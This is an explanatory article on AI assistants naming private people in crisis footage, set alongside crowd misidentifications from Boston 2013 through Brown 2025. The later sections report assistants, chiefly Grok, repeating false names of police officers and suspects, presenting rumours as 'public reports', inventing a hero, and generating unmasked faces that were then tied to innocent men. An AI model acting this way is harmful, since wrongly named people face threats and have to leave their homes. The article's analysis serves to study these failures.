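# When should an AI assistant name a private person seen in viral crisis footage?

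## What is an assistant being asked when someone shows it a clip and says "Who is this?"

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok accept pictures, and many can search the web before they answer. People use them to follow the news and to ask who appears in it. That question does little harm when the picture shows a head of state, but it can do a good deal when the picture comes from crisis footage. Crisis footage is images or video of an unfolding or newly disclosed event, such as a shooting, a riot or a disputed arrest, that spread before the facts are settled. Many of the people in it are private persons, who hold no public office and had no public profile before the event, and a name attached to one of them on the first evening can stay attached for years.

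Questions of this kind are ordinary. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges between users of the platform X and its assistant Grok, from March to May 2025, by what the user wanted. Information requests were the largest class, at 36.6% of the total, and the paper gives "Who is in this picture?" as an example. Requests to verify something made up another 17.8%. Information requests also include questions about surnames and film plots, so the share of questions about a person is smaller than 36.6%, and the share about a crisis is smaller still.

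### Four ways to a name

In an invented case, a twelve-second clip shows a man in a green work jacket knocking another man to the ground outside a railway station. A woman films from the steps, and a police officer runs in at the end. A user uploads a still and types "Who is this?" The user presumably means the man in the jacket, but could mean the man on the ground. An assistant could reach an attribution, the claim that a particular named person is the one shown, in four ways.

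The assistant could try to match the face. Face recognition software compares measurements of a face with stored faces to find or confirm an identity. A general assistant may have no stored faces to search, but it does retain information from its training. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an image can prompt a model to output sensitive information from memory. Models seem to remember famous people better. In July 2025, Max Woolf showed six models the same photographs for his blog, minimaxir (2025). Four named Barack Obama, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined. None of the six named Woolf, whose picture had been on social media since 2018. The test was small, and newer models have since appeared. Woolf thought later models might start to identify people who are not public figures.

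Contextual identification finds a name from captions, clothing, place, documents or web searches, without matching the face. Suppose the green jacket carries a roofing firm's logo, the caption gives the town, and the firm's website lists four employees. The key step is tying scattered images, documents and cues to one individual, which *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of privacy risks, calls "identity linkage." Models are good at collecting the cues. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), every model tested beat the human average at inferring private attributes from synthetic social media posts, even though the people could use search engines and language models. On occupation, Google's Gemini scored 92 and the humans 55.

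Knowing someone's occupation isn't enough to name them, and context can mislead even when the reasoning is sensible. One of Woolf's pictures was a poster for the 2025 *Fantastic Four* film. Meta's Llama 4 Scout correctly identified the title but listed actors from an older film about the same characters. Work jackets can mislead too, because people lend them, sell them and keep them after leaving the firm.

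An assistant could also repeat a name already in circulation. Suppose one post names the man and thirty accounts copy it. The assistant searches, finds thirty-one posts that agree, and passes the name on. The copies add no evidence, because only sources that established the name independently count, and here there is at most one. A published correction doesn't reliably displace a rumour either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims spreading online, and got misinformation back both before and after it had written about that material.

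The last act is to answer a confirmation request, in which the user supplies the name and asks whether it is right. The user already has the rumour and lacks only a second opinion, which a "yes" provides. This act can still seem the most innocent of the four because the assistant introduces no name. Assistants receive a very large number of short checking questions. *Fact-check?* (2026) took a 10% sample of replies on X that asked Grok questions such as "is this true" or "is this correct" in January and February 2026, and recovered Grok's answers to 36,053 of them, about three quarters of the sample. That implies roughly 480,000 such questions in two months, about claims of every sort.

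An assistant can confirm an identity, deny it or withhold judgment. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) describes all three responses in a case about authenticity rather than identity. Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

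A question can also presuppose who the person is. If the user asks why a named man attacked someone at the station, an assistant that discusses his motives has confirmed that he was the attacker without considering whether he was. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in August 2026 to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises.

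A rule about faces governs only the first of these acts. In 2024 Anthropic told Claude to respond as if "completely face blind". The instruction was in Claude's system prompt, the standing text a company places before a conversation, part of which Willison (2024) reproduced. But face-blind people routinely recognise their friends by voice, gait, clothes and the place where they expect to meet them. Anthropic evidently saw the difficulty, because in the same prompt it also barred Claude from naming any human in an image with a face in it, and then had to add a clause for users who supply the name themselves.

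Even a broader rule leaves gaps. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's current guide for developers, prohibits using Claude to name people in images and warns that the model will refuse. A user can avoid this rule by accident if they leave out the picture and ask, "Who is the man in the station clip?" A web search then leads to the same thirty-one posts. For a private person, a ban on face matching therefore probably stops the act that an assistant is least able to perform from memory, but not the acts that spread a rumour.

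### From picture to answer

Multimodal assistants take in images as well as text. Anthropic documents how Claude, for example, processes a still. If a user sends an animation, Claude uses only the first frame, so it misses everything that happened before and after. It receives no metadata, including any time and place the phone recorded in the file. It scales down large images and processes every image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches, and a face 56 pixels across, which is plausible for someone filmed from the far side of a street, fills about four of them. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with low-quality or very small images and cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated.

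The model processes the image patches and the user's words together and writes its reply a piece at a time. If web search is available, it can first write a query, typically in words taken from the picture and caption, perhaps the town, "station attack" and "green jacket". The search tool returns pages, and the model uses their text along with the image and the user's words to write its answer. None of these steps requires comparing the man in the still with the man the pages name. The search can show that people have attached a name to the clip, but not whether they were right, and a fluent answer can easily obscure that difference.

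The answer can also depend on the user's settings. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists web search among the features users can turn on and off, so two people who send the same still to the same assistant may get answers based on different information.

Bobek and colleagues found that Grok replied after a median of 2.68 minutes. On X, users can also write corrections called Community Notes, which other users rate, and the first note rated helpful appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post. Among posts that eventually received a helpful note, 85.7% had drawn a question to Grok before the note became visible. The median reply got only 44 views, which limits the damage from any one reply, but the people who asked got their answer before a correction was visible.

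### Confidence and withholding

Simply stating a name does not tell the reader how likely it is to be right. An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it makes at 90% confidence are true. Withholding means answering the rest of a question without giving a name. In the station case, the assistant might describe what the clip shows and report that the police have named nobody.

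The two ideas depend on each other. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant gets 100 requests to name someone in crisis footage. It is 95% confident in its candidate in 60 of them and 60% confident in the other 40.

| Policy | Right names given | Wrong names given | Right names withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name someone every time | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Withhold at 60%, name at 95% | 57 | 3 | 24 |

Withholding names prevents 16 of the 19 misidentifications, but it also leaves out 24 correct names. Some of those 24 may be names that should have stayed private anyway. Where a name was well established and appropriate to give, refusing is over-withholding, which is also an error because it denies a reporter or a worried relative information they could have had.

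Now suppose the assistant attaches 95% confidence to all 100 names. It is still right 81 times, but it cannot tell which answers to withhold. An assistant that attached 81% to every name would be perfectly calibrated and have the same problem. To be useful for deciding when to withhold a name, confidence has to match accuracy on average and separate the strong cases from the weak ones.

How well current assistants calibrate their confidence when naming people is largely unknown. Bobek and colleagues cite a comparison by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) in which Grok's replies agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. That figure covers factual claims in general and does not account for stated confidence, so it does not measure calibration. It does suggest that anyone who treats a flat "yes" from Grok as near-certain is trusting it too much. Tuning an assistant to a benchmark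 can also make its calibration worse. *MultiPriv* counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures, which is reasonable for a test of capability, but an assistant tuned to that score would learn to guess.

### Whose name it is

Even a correct name can cause harm, and how much depends first on who the person was before the clip. A public figure is someone who holds public office or already had a public profile, such as a minister, a film star or the head of a large company. Public figures still have private lives. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the assistant should give out a public official's office number but decline to give the personal one.

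Someone made briefly famous by one video is a hard case, and company categories do not settle it. For a 2023 safety report, OpenAI tested an early image-reading model on photographs of celebrities, public servants and politicians, "semi-private" people and private people, using its own employees for the last two groups. An employee with a modest public presence is not much like the woman on the station steps, whose shout at the attacker has become a joke that millions repeat.

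By the definition above, she is still a private person, because her public profile began with the event. If circulation alone could make her a public figure, people could justify naming her simply by spreading the clip. Her own actions can change her position. If she gives a television interview under her own name, that name becomes public in connection with the clip, but her employer and street do not. This sort of fame also fades, so a name that was widely known in March may deserve more care the following year.

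The person's role in the footage matters at least as much.

| Role | What a name can do |
|---|---|
| Suspect | Help the police find a dangerous person, or send strangers to the home of someone no court has tried |
| Victim | Bring offers of help, or tell a family about a death before the police reach them |
| Bystander | Give investigators a witness, or tie someone who did nothing to a crime in every later search |
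| Rescuer | Bring thanks and credit, or put the rescuer within reach of the attacker's friends |
| Official on duty | Let the public hold the official to account, or bring threats to the official's family |
| Missing person | Bring the person home, or lead someone they fled from to their door |

In the first hours, people's roles in the event are uncertain. The man in the green jacket may be the attacker, or he may have stopped the man on the ground from stabbing somebody ten seconds before the filming began. In the second case, the assistant could name him correctly and everyone could still wrongly conclude that he was the attacker.

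### Two questions

When someone asks "Who is this?", the assistant has to decide whether it has the right name and whether it should give that name even if it is right. The first question depends on evidence, such as independent sources, the quality of the image, or official confirmation, which is a name given on the record by the police, a court or another responsible authority. The second depends on the consequences and on what the person in the picture can fairly expect. OpenAI's instruction to its assistant not to provide private information "even if the information is available somewhere online" addresses only the second question. That question remains even when the evidence is strong, because a perfectly calibrated assistant could be 99% sure of a dead man's name an hour before his parents learn of his death. The naming threshold connects the two questions. It is the probability of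 being right above which giving the name does more good than harm.

A user may name someone and ask the assistant to confirm that he is the man in the clip. If the assistant says "no" to every wrong name and declines to comment on the right one, its refusal confirms the guess, and a user with a short list of suspects can find the man by elimination. To protect him, the assistant has to decline in the same words whether the guess is right or wrong. This means that some wrongly named people go without a clear denial that would help them. The assistant can still pass on a denial that the police or the person has already made in public, since doing so reveals nothing about the man's identity beyond what they have already disclosed.

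## What happened when crowds tried to name people in footage?

People asked strangers to name faces in crisis footage long before they could ask an AI assistant. Those cases are the closest available test of the practice, but the record is skewed because mostly the striking failures and successes get written up. Nobody seems to have measured how often crowds name the right person.

### Boston, April 2013

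On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people, and the FBI asked the public for photographs and video. Reddit users set up a forum called r/findbostonbombers, where they went through the pictures, circled people with bags and posted the marked copies for others to examine. The FBI had published images of the remains of a bag that had probably held a bomb, and Good Morning America described users comparing these with the straps, buckles and tags on onlookers' bags.

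This method always produced a suspect, whether or not the bomber was in any of the photographs. Many people in a marathon crowd carry dark backpacks, and the owner of the closest match came under suspicion. The New York Post put two men the forum had picked out on its front page, which led to a lawsuit. In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) put the number of people misidentified during the Boston hunt at four.

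Shortly after 5pm on Thursday 18 April, the FBI released grainy images of two suspects. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing since 16 March. His family had spent the month spreading his picture as widely as they could, which made his face easy to find and compare. Their Facebook page was called "Help Us Find Sunil Tripathi", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015).

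Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015) traced the speculation that followed on Twitter in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*. At 7:38pm a user wrote that some might see a likeness, but that the FBI photos were "too grainy to say for sure". Nine minutes later another user named Tripathi as one of the bombers and added, "I'm calling it". A former classmate was among those who saw a resemblance. According to Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013), a Reddit thread included the question, "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?"

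The rumour stayed small for about seven hours. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) found one to three tweets a minute between 8pm and 2am, most of them speculative. By then the real suspects had shot a police officer and fought a gun battle in nearby Watertown, and many people were following the police radio online. At 2:43am a Twitter user wrote that Boston police had identified Tripathi and another man. At 2:50am a second user attributed the names to the police scanner. No one on the scanner ever named Tripathi as a suspect, but false tweets about him rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 by about 3am.

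Journalists helped spread the name. Employees of BuzzFeed and Politico passed it on, according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*, and WWNO (2013), a New Orleans radio station, traced its spread as far as a news anchor in Connecticut. Even after the identification had proved false, the New Statesman (2013) treated the scanner report as a genuine police mistake and pointed out that Reddit had "called it" first. One guess had come to look like two findings, a likeness spotted by a crowd and an identification made by the police, although there was no independent source. Even if an officer had read the name over the radio, it would have been a lead for other officers to check, not official confirmation.

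At three that morning, an assistant with web search would have found thousands of posts that agreed on a name, some from working reporters, and an apparent police source. It would have reached the wrong answer whether it counted sources or trusted journalists.

### How the rumour spread and stopped

Starbird's group collected 29,416 tweets that mentioned Tripathi and sorted them by hand. The first count gave 22,819 tweets of misinformation and 4,485 corrections, about five to one. The second paper coded the same material more finely:

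| What the tweet did | Tweets | Share of total | Share that were retweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the rumour as fact | 19,024 | 69% | 80% |
| Speculated | 2,620 | 10% | 73% |
| Passed it on with some doubt | 1,222 | 4% | 71% |
| Questioned it | 546 | 2% | 50% |
| Corrected it | 4,110 | 15% | 71% |

The third row is the most relevant to how an assistant should talk. A tweet that called the identification probable but unconfirmed still put Tripathi's name beside the bombing, and the next person to repeat the claim could easily drop the hedge. Few tweets openly questioned the identification.

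These figures are best treated as minimums, because the researchers collected only tweets containing words such as "boston" or "bomb", at no more than 50 a second, and lost data during several outages. They also counted posts, so nobody knows how many people read them.

Corrections eventually outnumbered the misinformation. They came close at 5:21am, as users quoted an NBC statement that Tripathi was not a suspect. They passed it at 6:48am, almost exactly four hours after the scanner tweet, as users shared an Associated Press report naming one of the Tsarnaev brothers, the real suspects. This was a good recovery by the standards of that week. For another false story, about a girl killed while running the race, Starbird and colleagues found 44 tweets of misinformation for every correction. I think the difference owes a lot to officials and news agencies supplying the right names.

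Tripathi's sister Sangeeta received 58 calls between 3am and 4am, according to Poynter, a journalism institute, and one reporter told her, "This is your one opportunity to save your brother's life." The family suspended the Facebook page they had set up to find him. A Twitter user noticed and called the page's disappearance "weird". Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing, and his body was found on 23 April.

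Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". The forum's moderator also apologised, and said the episode showed why the forum had a rule against posting personal information before it was confirmed. The existing rule didn't stop the thread, and it didn't apply on Twitter, where most of the damage happened.

### A T-shirt and an invented name

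In August 2017 white nationalists marched with torches through Charlottesville, Virginia, and a photograph showed one of them in a shirt reading "Arkansas Engineering". Social media users trying to identify him decided he was Kyle Quinn, a bearded engineering professor at the University of Arkansas. Quinn told Daniel Victor of the New York Times that he had been in Arkansas that evening, about a thousand miles away. Strangers demanded that the university fire him and posted his home address, and he and his wife went to stay with a colleague.

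Using the shirt to identify the man was contextual identification, much like using the roofing firm's jacket in the invented station case. The shirt narrowed the field to people who had studied or worked at Arkansas, or had got hold of a shirt some other way. A professor with a staff page is far easier to find than a former student without one, so the search was probably biased towards Quinn from the start. The missing-person appeal for Tripathi had also made him easy to find. An assistant that searches the web will have the same bias, since it can only propose people it finds there.

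On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police did not publish his name because he was under 18. Within hours, posts on X gave an invented name, not based on any likeness, and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat. A website called Channel3Now published this as news. Merseyside Police said the next day that the name was wrong. That evening rioters attacked police officers and a mosque in Southport, and disorder spread to other towns over the following week.

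The false name may well have helped to start the violence, but two official reports published in 2025 did not separate its effect from that of the wider story about a migrant attacker. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that the shortage of official information had left a vacuum in which misinformation grew, but it could not say whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned and coordinated the riots, and described a mixture of causes that included online content. Rioting continued after 1 August, when a judge let the press name the actual suspect, who was born in Cardiff, so correcting the name was not enough to end the violence.

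### The Capitol volunteers

The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was much better suited to identification by crowds. More than 2,000 people took part, and many filmed themselves or each other. The FBI published pictures of people it wanted to identify, and a community formed on Twitter under the hashtag #SeditionHunters. Yu and colleagues collected a year of the community's tweets (321,662 tweets from 65,282 users) and used software to group them by topic.

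The volunteers separated finding a person in the footage from naming that person. They labeled each unknown person with either the FBI's number or a nickname based on appearance, such as #lordlonghair. They collected images of each person from different videos into one poster and tracked progress in shared spreadsheets. One website mapped more than 8,000 videos in chronological order. With enough angles, a volunteer could follow a man through the afternoon by his hat without knowing who he was.

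The posters had instructions to contact the FBI with names and the line "Please DO NOT post names on social media". One volunteer built a face recognition tool that returned similar faces from the footage, but deliberately did not link them to names for fear of serious misidentifications.

A few accounts did most of the organising. Only 1.58% of accounts in the retweet network had more than ten connections, while 63% had one. That probably made the rule easier to keep, because most participants were passing on a poster with the instruction already printed on it. But Yu and colleagues found no system for monitoring or enforcing the rule, and warned that it would be easy to spread disinformation through a community centred on so few accounts.

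The volunteers' work contributed to numerous arrests and court cases, but the study did not measure how many of their identifications were right. It could not have done so from tweets, because the volunteers were supposed to send names to the FBI privately. The public record includes arrests but not the wrong tips that agents discarded. Some people online also didn't follow the volunteers' rule and named people publicly. In the first days after the attack, users accused a retired Chicago firefighter of throwing a fire extinguisher at police, when he had been at home in Chicago.

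### Two posts about the Brown University shooting

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown, where Tripathi had studied. Police detained a man and released him late the next day. Rhode Island's attorney general said there was "no basis" to consider him a person of interest, according to Brown University's *Community Advisory* (2025). The media had already reported his name. People online then posted photographs of a second innocent man who had the same name, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal.

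Police released footage of a masked man walking near the campus, and on Monday 15 December two people posted about him. One, an anonymous X user, put pictures of a student, Mustapha Kharbouch, beside the police footage. According to AFP's account in Leader Publications, users compared Kharbouch's body and gait with the suspect's and pointed to his pro-Palestinian activism. Within hours they had spread his picture and email address, and he was receiving death threats. A US assistant attorney general also amplified the accusation.

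Brown removed web pages that mentioned him, and people took the removal as a clue. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025) reports that users targeted him after his profile disappeared. But Muslim Advocates (2025), the legal group that published his statement, says the accusations began before the removal, which it calls a standard precaution for someone whose details have spread online. As with the Tripathis' Facebook page, a step meant to protect an innocent person looked like a sign of guilt to people who already suspected him. An assistant that found a deleted profile could make the same mistake.

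The other post, on Reddit, named nobody. The man who wrote it, whom police call John, said police should look into "a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental". He had met the driver in person, so he didn't need to recognise him from the footage. *How a Reddit post blew open the Brown University shooting case* (Barajas, 2025) reports that John came across him in a bathroom of the building about two hours before the shooting, followed him outside and exchanged words with him.

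The Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026) shows how much work it took to get from that post to a name. By the Monday, wounded students had confirmed that the man in the stills was, or appeared to be, the gunman. Investigators had estimated his height at between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 9 and noticed his distinctive walk, but they still did not know who he was. The Reddit post reached the tip centre on Tuesday. It stood out because it mentioned the car, which the videos released so far had not shown, so the poster could not have taken that detail from the news.

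Investigators reviewed their footage again and found a grey-blue Nissan. They traced it to a Boston rental office, where they found the name of a former Brown graduate student in the records. November video from the office showed him in the same two-tone jacket as the man in the footage. A judge approved an arrest warrant on 18 December, and officers found him dead that evening. His DNA matched DNA on ballistic evidence from the scene.

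Both the police and Kharbouch's accusers looked at gait. The police used it to link clips of an unknown man, and relied on the rental records for his name. The accusers used gait to identify the man as Kharbouch.

### Time, pictures and a second check

More time helps if people use it to check whether a name is right. The Boston crowd accused someone less than three hours after the FBI released its images, while a manhunt was under way. The Capitol volunteers could work for months, on people who had mostly gone home. Kharbouch's accusers had two days after the shooting, but they used the time to collect resemblances between Kharbouch and the person in the footage.

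Image quality explains less than one might expect about whether crowds named the right person. Abundant footage clearly helped at the Capitol, but at Charlottesville users named the wrong man even though the picture was sharp enough to read the shirt. In the Boston case, Reddit users found an unreleased photograph that seemed to show the second suspect more clearly, according to Nextgov, but it did not give them his name. At Brown, the gunman wore a mask, and Fortune (2025) reported that it also hindered face recognition software. The witness who helped there gave information about a car.

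Sending a name privately to investigators limits the harm if it is wrong, but doesn't make it more likely to be right. If 200 people each give a different name for the same man, at least 199 of the names are wrong. Those names mostly waste officers' time if they are sent to police, but if they are posted publicly, at least 199 innocent people may face what Quinn and Kharbouch faced. Private tips can be overlooked when there are many of them, however, and an independent review of the Providence response recommended managing them better, Boston 25 News reported.

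The second check seems to matter most, provided it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. The thousands of people who agreed that Tripathi resembled a blurred photograph were repeating one observation, while a rental record did not depend on what anybody thought the gunman looked like. Investigators can also be wrong early on, as they were when they first detained the wrong man at Brown, so a detention in the first hours is weak support for a name.

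An assistant usually has no access to rental records or unreleased video, and much of what it can find during a crisis comes from the crowd itself. It can still help a user who knows something. Reddit users who read John's post urged him to tell the FBI, and he said he had. An assistant could give the same advice and help the user write down what they saw, where and when, without proposing a name.

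## How have AI assistants come to name the wrong person?

In the first days of June 2026, people on X asked Grok to name the police officers in a video from Southampton, England. Grok gave two names, and both were wrong. The case is unusually well documented, partly because one of the people Grok named has spoken about it at length.

### Two names in Southampton

On 3 December 2025 a man stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student who was walking home from a night out. The killer told the police that Nowak had racially abused him. Officers believed him and handcuffed Nowak, who was telling them he had been stabbed. Nowak died soon afterwards. A judge jailed the killer for life on 1 June 2026, and that evening the public saw the officers' bodycam footage for the first time.

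Hampshire police did not name the officers. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, was still investigating them. A month later, the IOPC (2026) announced that two of them might face charges of gross misconduct, but it did not name them either. A name that circulated in June could have come from a leak or from somebody who knew the officers, but no official source had confirmed it.

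An old photograph of two Hampshire officers, a woman and a man, circulated online. It appears to come from articles in which the Hampshire Police Federation, the force's staff association, publicised their nomination for a national bravery award, according to Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*. The woman, Christi Hill, had left the force in April 2024, about 20 months before the murder. The man was still serving but was abroad that night. The federation confirmed that neither had been involved.

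Nobody seems to know why people settled on this picture, though it may be partly because it was easy to find. Most constables have no web page that gives their face, name and force together, but publicity for an award includes all three. The professor whom users blamed for the Charlottesville march had been similarly easy to find.

In Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, Hill recalls that the accusation first brought one or two derogatory comments, which didn't much bother her, and four to five hours later an "onslaught of thousands of people". Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Police officers in hiding and false images*, found false identifications in several languages, some with more than a million views. People also linked Hill to a still from the bodycam footage that somebody had doctored to give an officer's hand long, claw-like nails.

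By Tuesday 2 June, the day after the footage came out, the male officer had received death threats. That day the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that an officer unrelated to the case had been forced to move to protect himself and his family (*Home Secretary response to Henry Nowak case*). The police later moved Hill as well, and she spoke to Metro from a safe house for *‘I was called a murderer and predator over Henry Nowak’s death* (2026). Strangers had also published officers' home addresses.

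Elon Musk, whose companies run both X and Grok, joined in. Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel report in *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’* that he asked his 240 million followers about the wrong man, "When is this scumbag going to prison?"

### What Grok added

Grok's false post is no longer on X, but a Sky News report carried by Q Radio quotes the post as beginning "Public reports and identifications in the Henry Nowak bodycam footage name" Hill. The post then named the male officer and described a third officer as unidentified.

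Read literally, that sentence is about what other people had published, and they had published Hill's name. But users had asked who the officers were and would naturally take it as the answer. The phrase "public reports" also makes copies of one mistaken post sound like journalism. Leaving the third officer unnamed may have made the answer more convincing, because admitting a gap suggests that the rest has been checked.

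Grok might have caught the mistake in Hill's case. She had left the police long before the murder, and an assistant that looked into her career might have found that out. The same check would not have helped her former colleague. He was a serving officer in the right force, and a web search was unlikely to show where he was on one night in December. Innocent people often have an alibi that nobody has had any reason to publish, so an assistant that gives a name unless it finds a reason not to would at best have cleared Hill and still accused him.

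It is much harder to say how much of the harm Grok caused. The posts came first, and a single one could reach a million people, whereas the median Grok reply in the study by Bobek and colleagues got 44 views. The male officer had already moved by Tuesday, and the published accounts don't give the hour of Grok's first false reply. The threats might well have come without Grok. Its particular effect was on people who doubted the rumour. Hill told Full Fact she was concerned that people were using it as a "fact-checking tool", and anyone who did so saw Grok repeat the rumour and appear to endorse it.

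Grok later acknowledged its error, according to Full Fact. Hill published a denial on LinkedIn on Wednesday 3 June. That Friday she told Metro that she had been left to set the record straight by herself, and that the force was still deciding what to say. Police have some reason to hesitate, because each person they clear makes it easier to identify the real officers by elimination. But Hampshire has thousands of officers, so clearing two of them would have been almost no help to anyone trying to do that.

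Hill has called on AI companies to act, but she does not appear to have filed a legal claim. One headline said she had sued, but the story under it reported only that she had accused Grok.

### Other routes to a wrong name

Grok had made a similar mistake nine months earlier. A gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025, and the authorities did not name a suspect until 12 September. CBS News found ten posts from before then in which Grok misidentified the suspect, repeating a name that users were already sharing. By the time Grok replied that the identification was wrong, the person's name and face had spread across X.

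An assistant can also name a real person in the wrong role when nobody has accused them before. CBS News found that Google's AI Overview, the AI-generated summary above search results, had described the student who asked Kirk his last question as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. Google told CBS that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. News stories that week covered both the student's question and the FBI's search, often on the same page, so a summary could easily confuse the student with the person being sought. The student had been at the event and his name was correct, but the false role presented him as a murder suspect.

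Grok named the wrong rescuer after the Bondi Beach attack in Sydney partly because it drew on a fake news site that looked respectable. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event there and killed 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a tobacconist, wrestled a weapon from one of them. When people asked about this, Grok repeatedly credited an "Edward Crabtree", who does not exist, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025), published by The Sydney Morning Herald, also describes Grok amplifying false claims about the rescuer's identity.

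The hero was invented, so nobody had to go into hiding. The fake page is still worrying because whoever made it could have named a real person, and could have called that person a gunman. A rule to trust news sites over social media posts would have helped only if the assistant could also tell a real newspaper's page from a fake one.

Grok also misidentified the real rescuer in an image, mistaking the injured al Ahmed for an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* adds that Grok falsely claimed one of the victims had staged his injuries. These errors need a different explanation from the invented name, because a fake article about Crabtree would not lead Grok to mistake al Ahmed for a hostage. Grok may have found a misleading caption or relied on a loose resemblance to pictures in its training data, but its published answers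 do not show which.

### Faces made by software

In Minneapolis the false evidence was a picture. On 7 January 2026 a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car. People took stills of the agent from bystanders' videos and asked Grok to remove the mask. It returned a clear image of a man's bare face. NPR reported on how that face then spread with a name attached, and on how two real men who shared the name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, had to deal with the accusation. Neither had anything to do with the shooting. (Journalists found the agent's actual name through records, without needing to see his face.)

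An image generator asked to remove a mask from a photo invents the covered part of the face. The camera recorded cloth there, so the file has no information about the man's mouth or chin beyond the rough shape of the fabric. The software generates a mouth and chin that fit the visible parts of the image, such as the eyes, brow and lighting, and that resemble the many faces in its training data. Many different lower faces would fit equally well, so a second attempt with the same still can produce a different man.

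A hypothetical example shows how little the generated picture helps to identify the agent. Suppose the visible part of the face rules out 999 in every 1,000 men. The United States has roughly 130 million adult men, so about 130,000 would still fit. Only a handful of them might have a jaw like the one in the picture, but the AI made up that jaw, so they are no more likely than the rest to be the agent. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that neither AI nor any other technique could accurately reconstruct the face when half of it was hidden.

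The generated face is also more persuasive than the original. Viewers can see that a blurred or masked face could belong to many people, but the generated one is sharp, well lit and easy to compare with profile photographs. If someone runs it through a face search engine, the engine may well return a close match to the invented face, not to the person in the footage.

This had happened on a smaller scale after the Kirk shooting, when people used AI tools to sharpen the FBI's grainy stills of the suspect. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one of these pictures, then added a comment that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. Even law enforcement can apparently fail to notice at first that AI has altered a picture.

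A rule about names may not cover requests like these, because a user can ask for the mask to be removed without asking who the man is. Grok could generate the face, and other people could then add the name. To avoid misidentifications, an assistant has to refuse to generate the picture as well, or at least tell the user that the lower half of the face is made up. The second option is weaker, because people can crop out a label or post the image without the explanation.

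### Why so often Grok?

Most of the errors above are Grok's. That may be because of how Grok works, because it answers in public, or because journalists watch it more closely than its rivals.

Grok's public replies probably explain much of the pattern. When Grok answers somebody on X, anyone can read the reply, count it or take a screenshot. This allowed CBS News to find ten false posts about Kirk's killer, and Sky News to quote a post about Hill that had since disappeared. ChatGPT and Claude mostly answer one person at a time. If either of them told a user in June that Hill was the officer in the footage, other people would learn of it only if that user published the conversation. Grok would therefore dominate the list of known cases even if every assistant made the mistake equally often.

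Closer scrutiny of Grok adds to this imbalance. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) describes four incidents, including antisemitic posts that followed a change to Grok's instructions over the July 4 holiday weekend. That history gives reporters an obvious reason to check Grok after the next shooting. Collections of such cases can't correct for the imbalance. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, groups several press reports about the Bondi Beach errors together, which makes it a good place to find cases. But it is a poor basis for comparing companies because it mostly contains what journalists have already decided to cover.

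Grok's design arguably also makes these errors more likely. Grok searches X, where false names tend to appear within hours and long before the corrections. In July 2025 its published instructions, which The Decoder reproduced, told it to look for sources representing all parties when answering controversial queries, and to assume that the viewpoints of both the media and X users are biased. That advice is reasonable for opinions but much less useful for identifying someone in a video, which requires independent evidence, because people of every political persuasion can copy the same wrong name. The instructions also treat the viewpoints of a newspaper and a stranger similarly, although the newspaper is far more likely to have checked with the police.

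Those instructions were almost a year old when Grok named Hill, and the company may have changed them by then. Czopek judged that Grok's training and the material it aggregates had likely played a role in its hateful posts. The same factors could plausibly explain why it names the wrong people, but outsiders know too little about how Grok is built to confirm this.

Direct comparisons between assistants have produced different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false news claims in August 2025. Grok repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time, slightly less often than ChatGPT (40%) but much more often than Claude (10%). In the September 2026 case of the altered White House dinner photograph, IBTimes UK reported that only Grok vouched for the picture. The first comparison covered false claims in general and the second a single image, so neither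 shows how often each assistant names the wrong person. To measure that, someone would have to ask all of them the same questions about the same footage in the first hours of an event, before corrections arrive.

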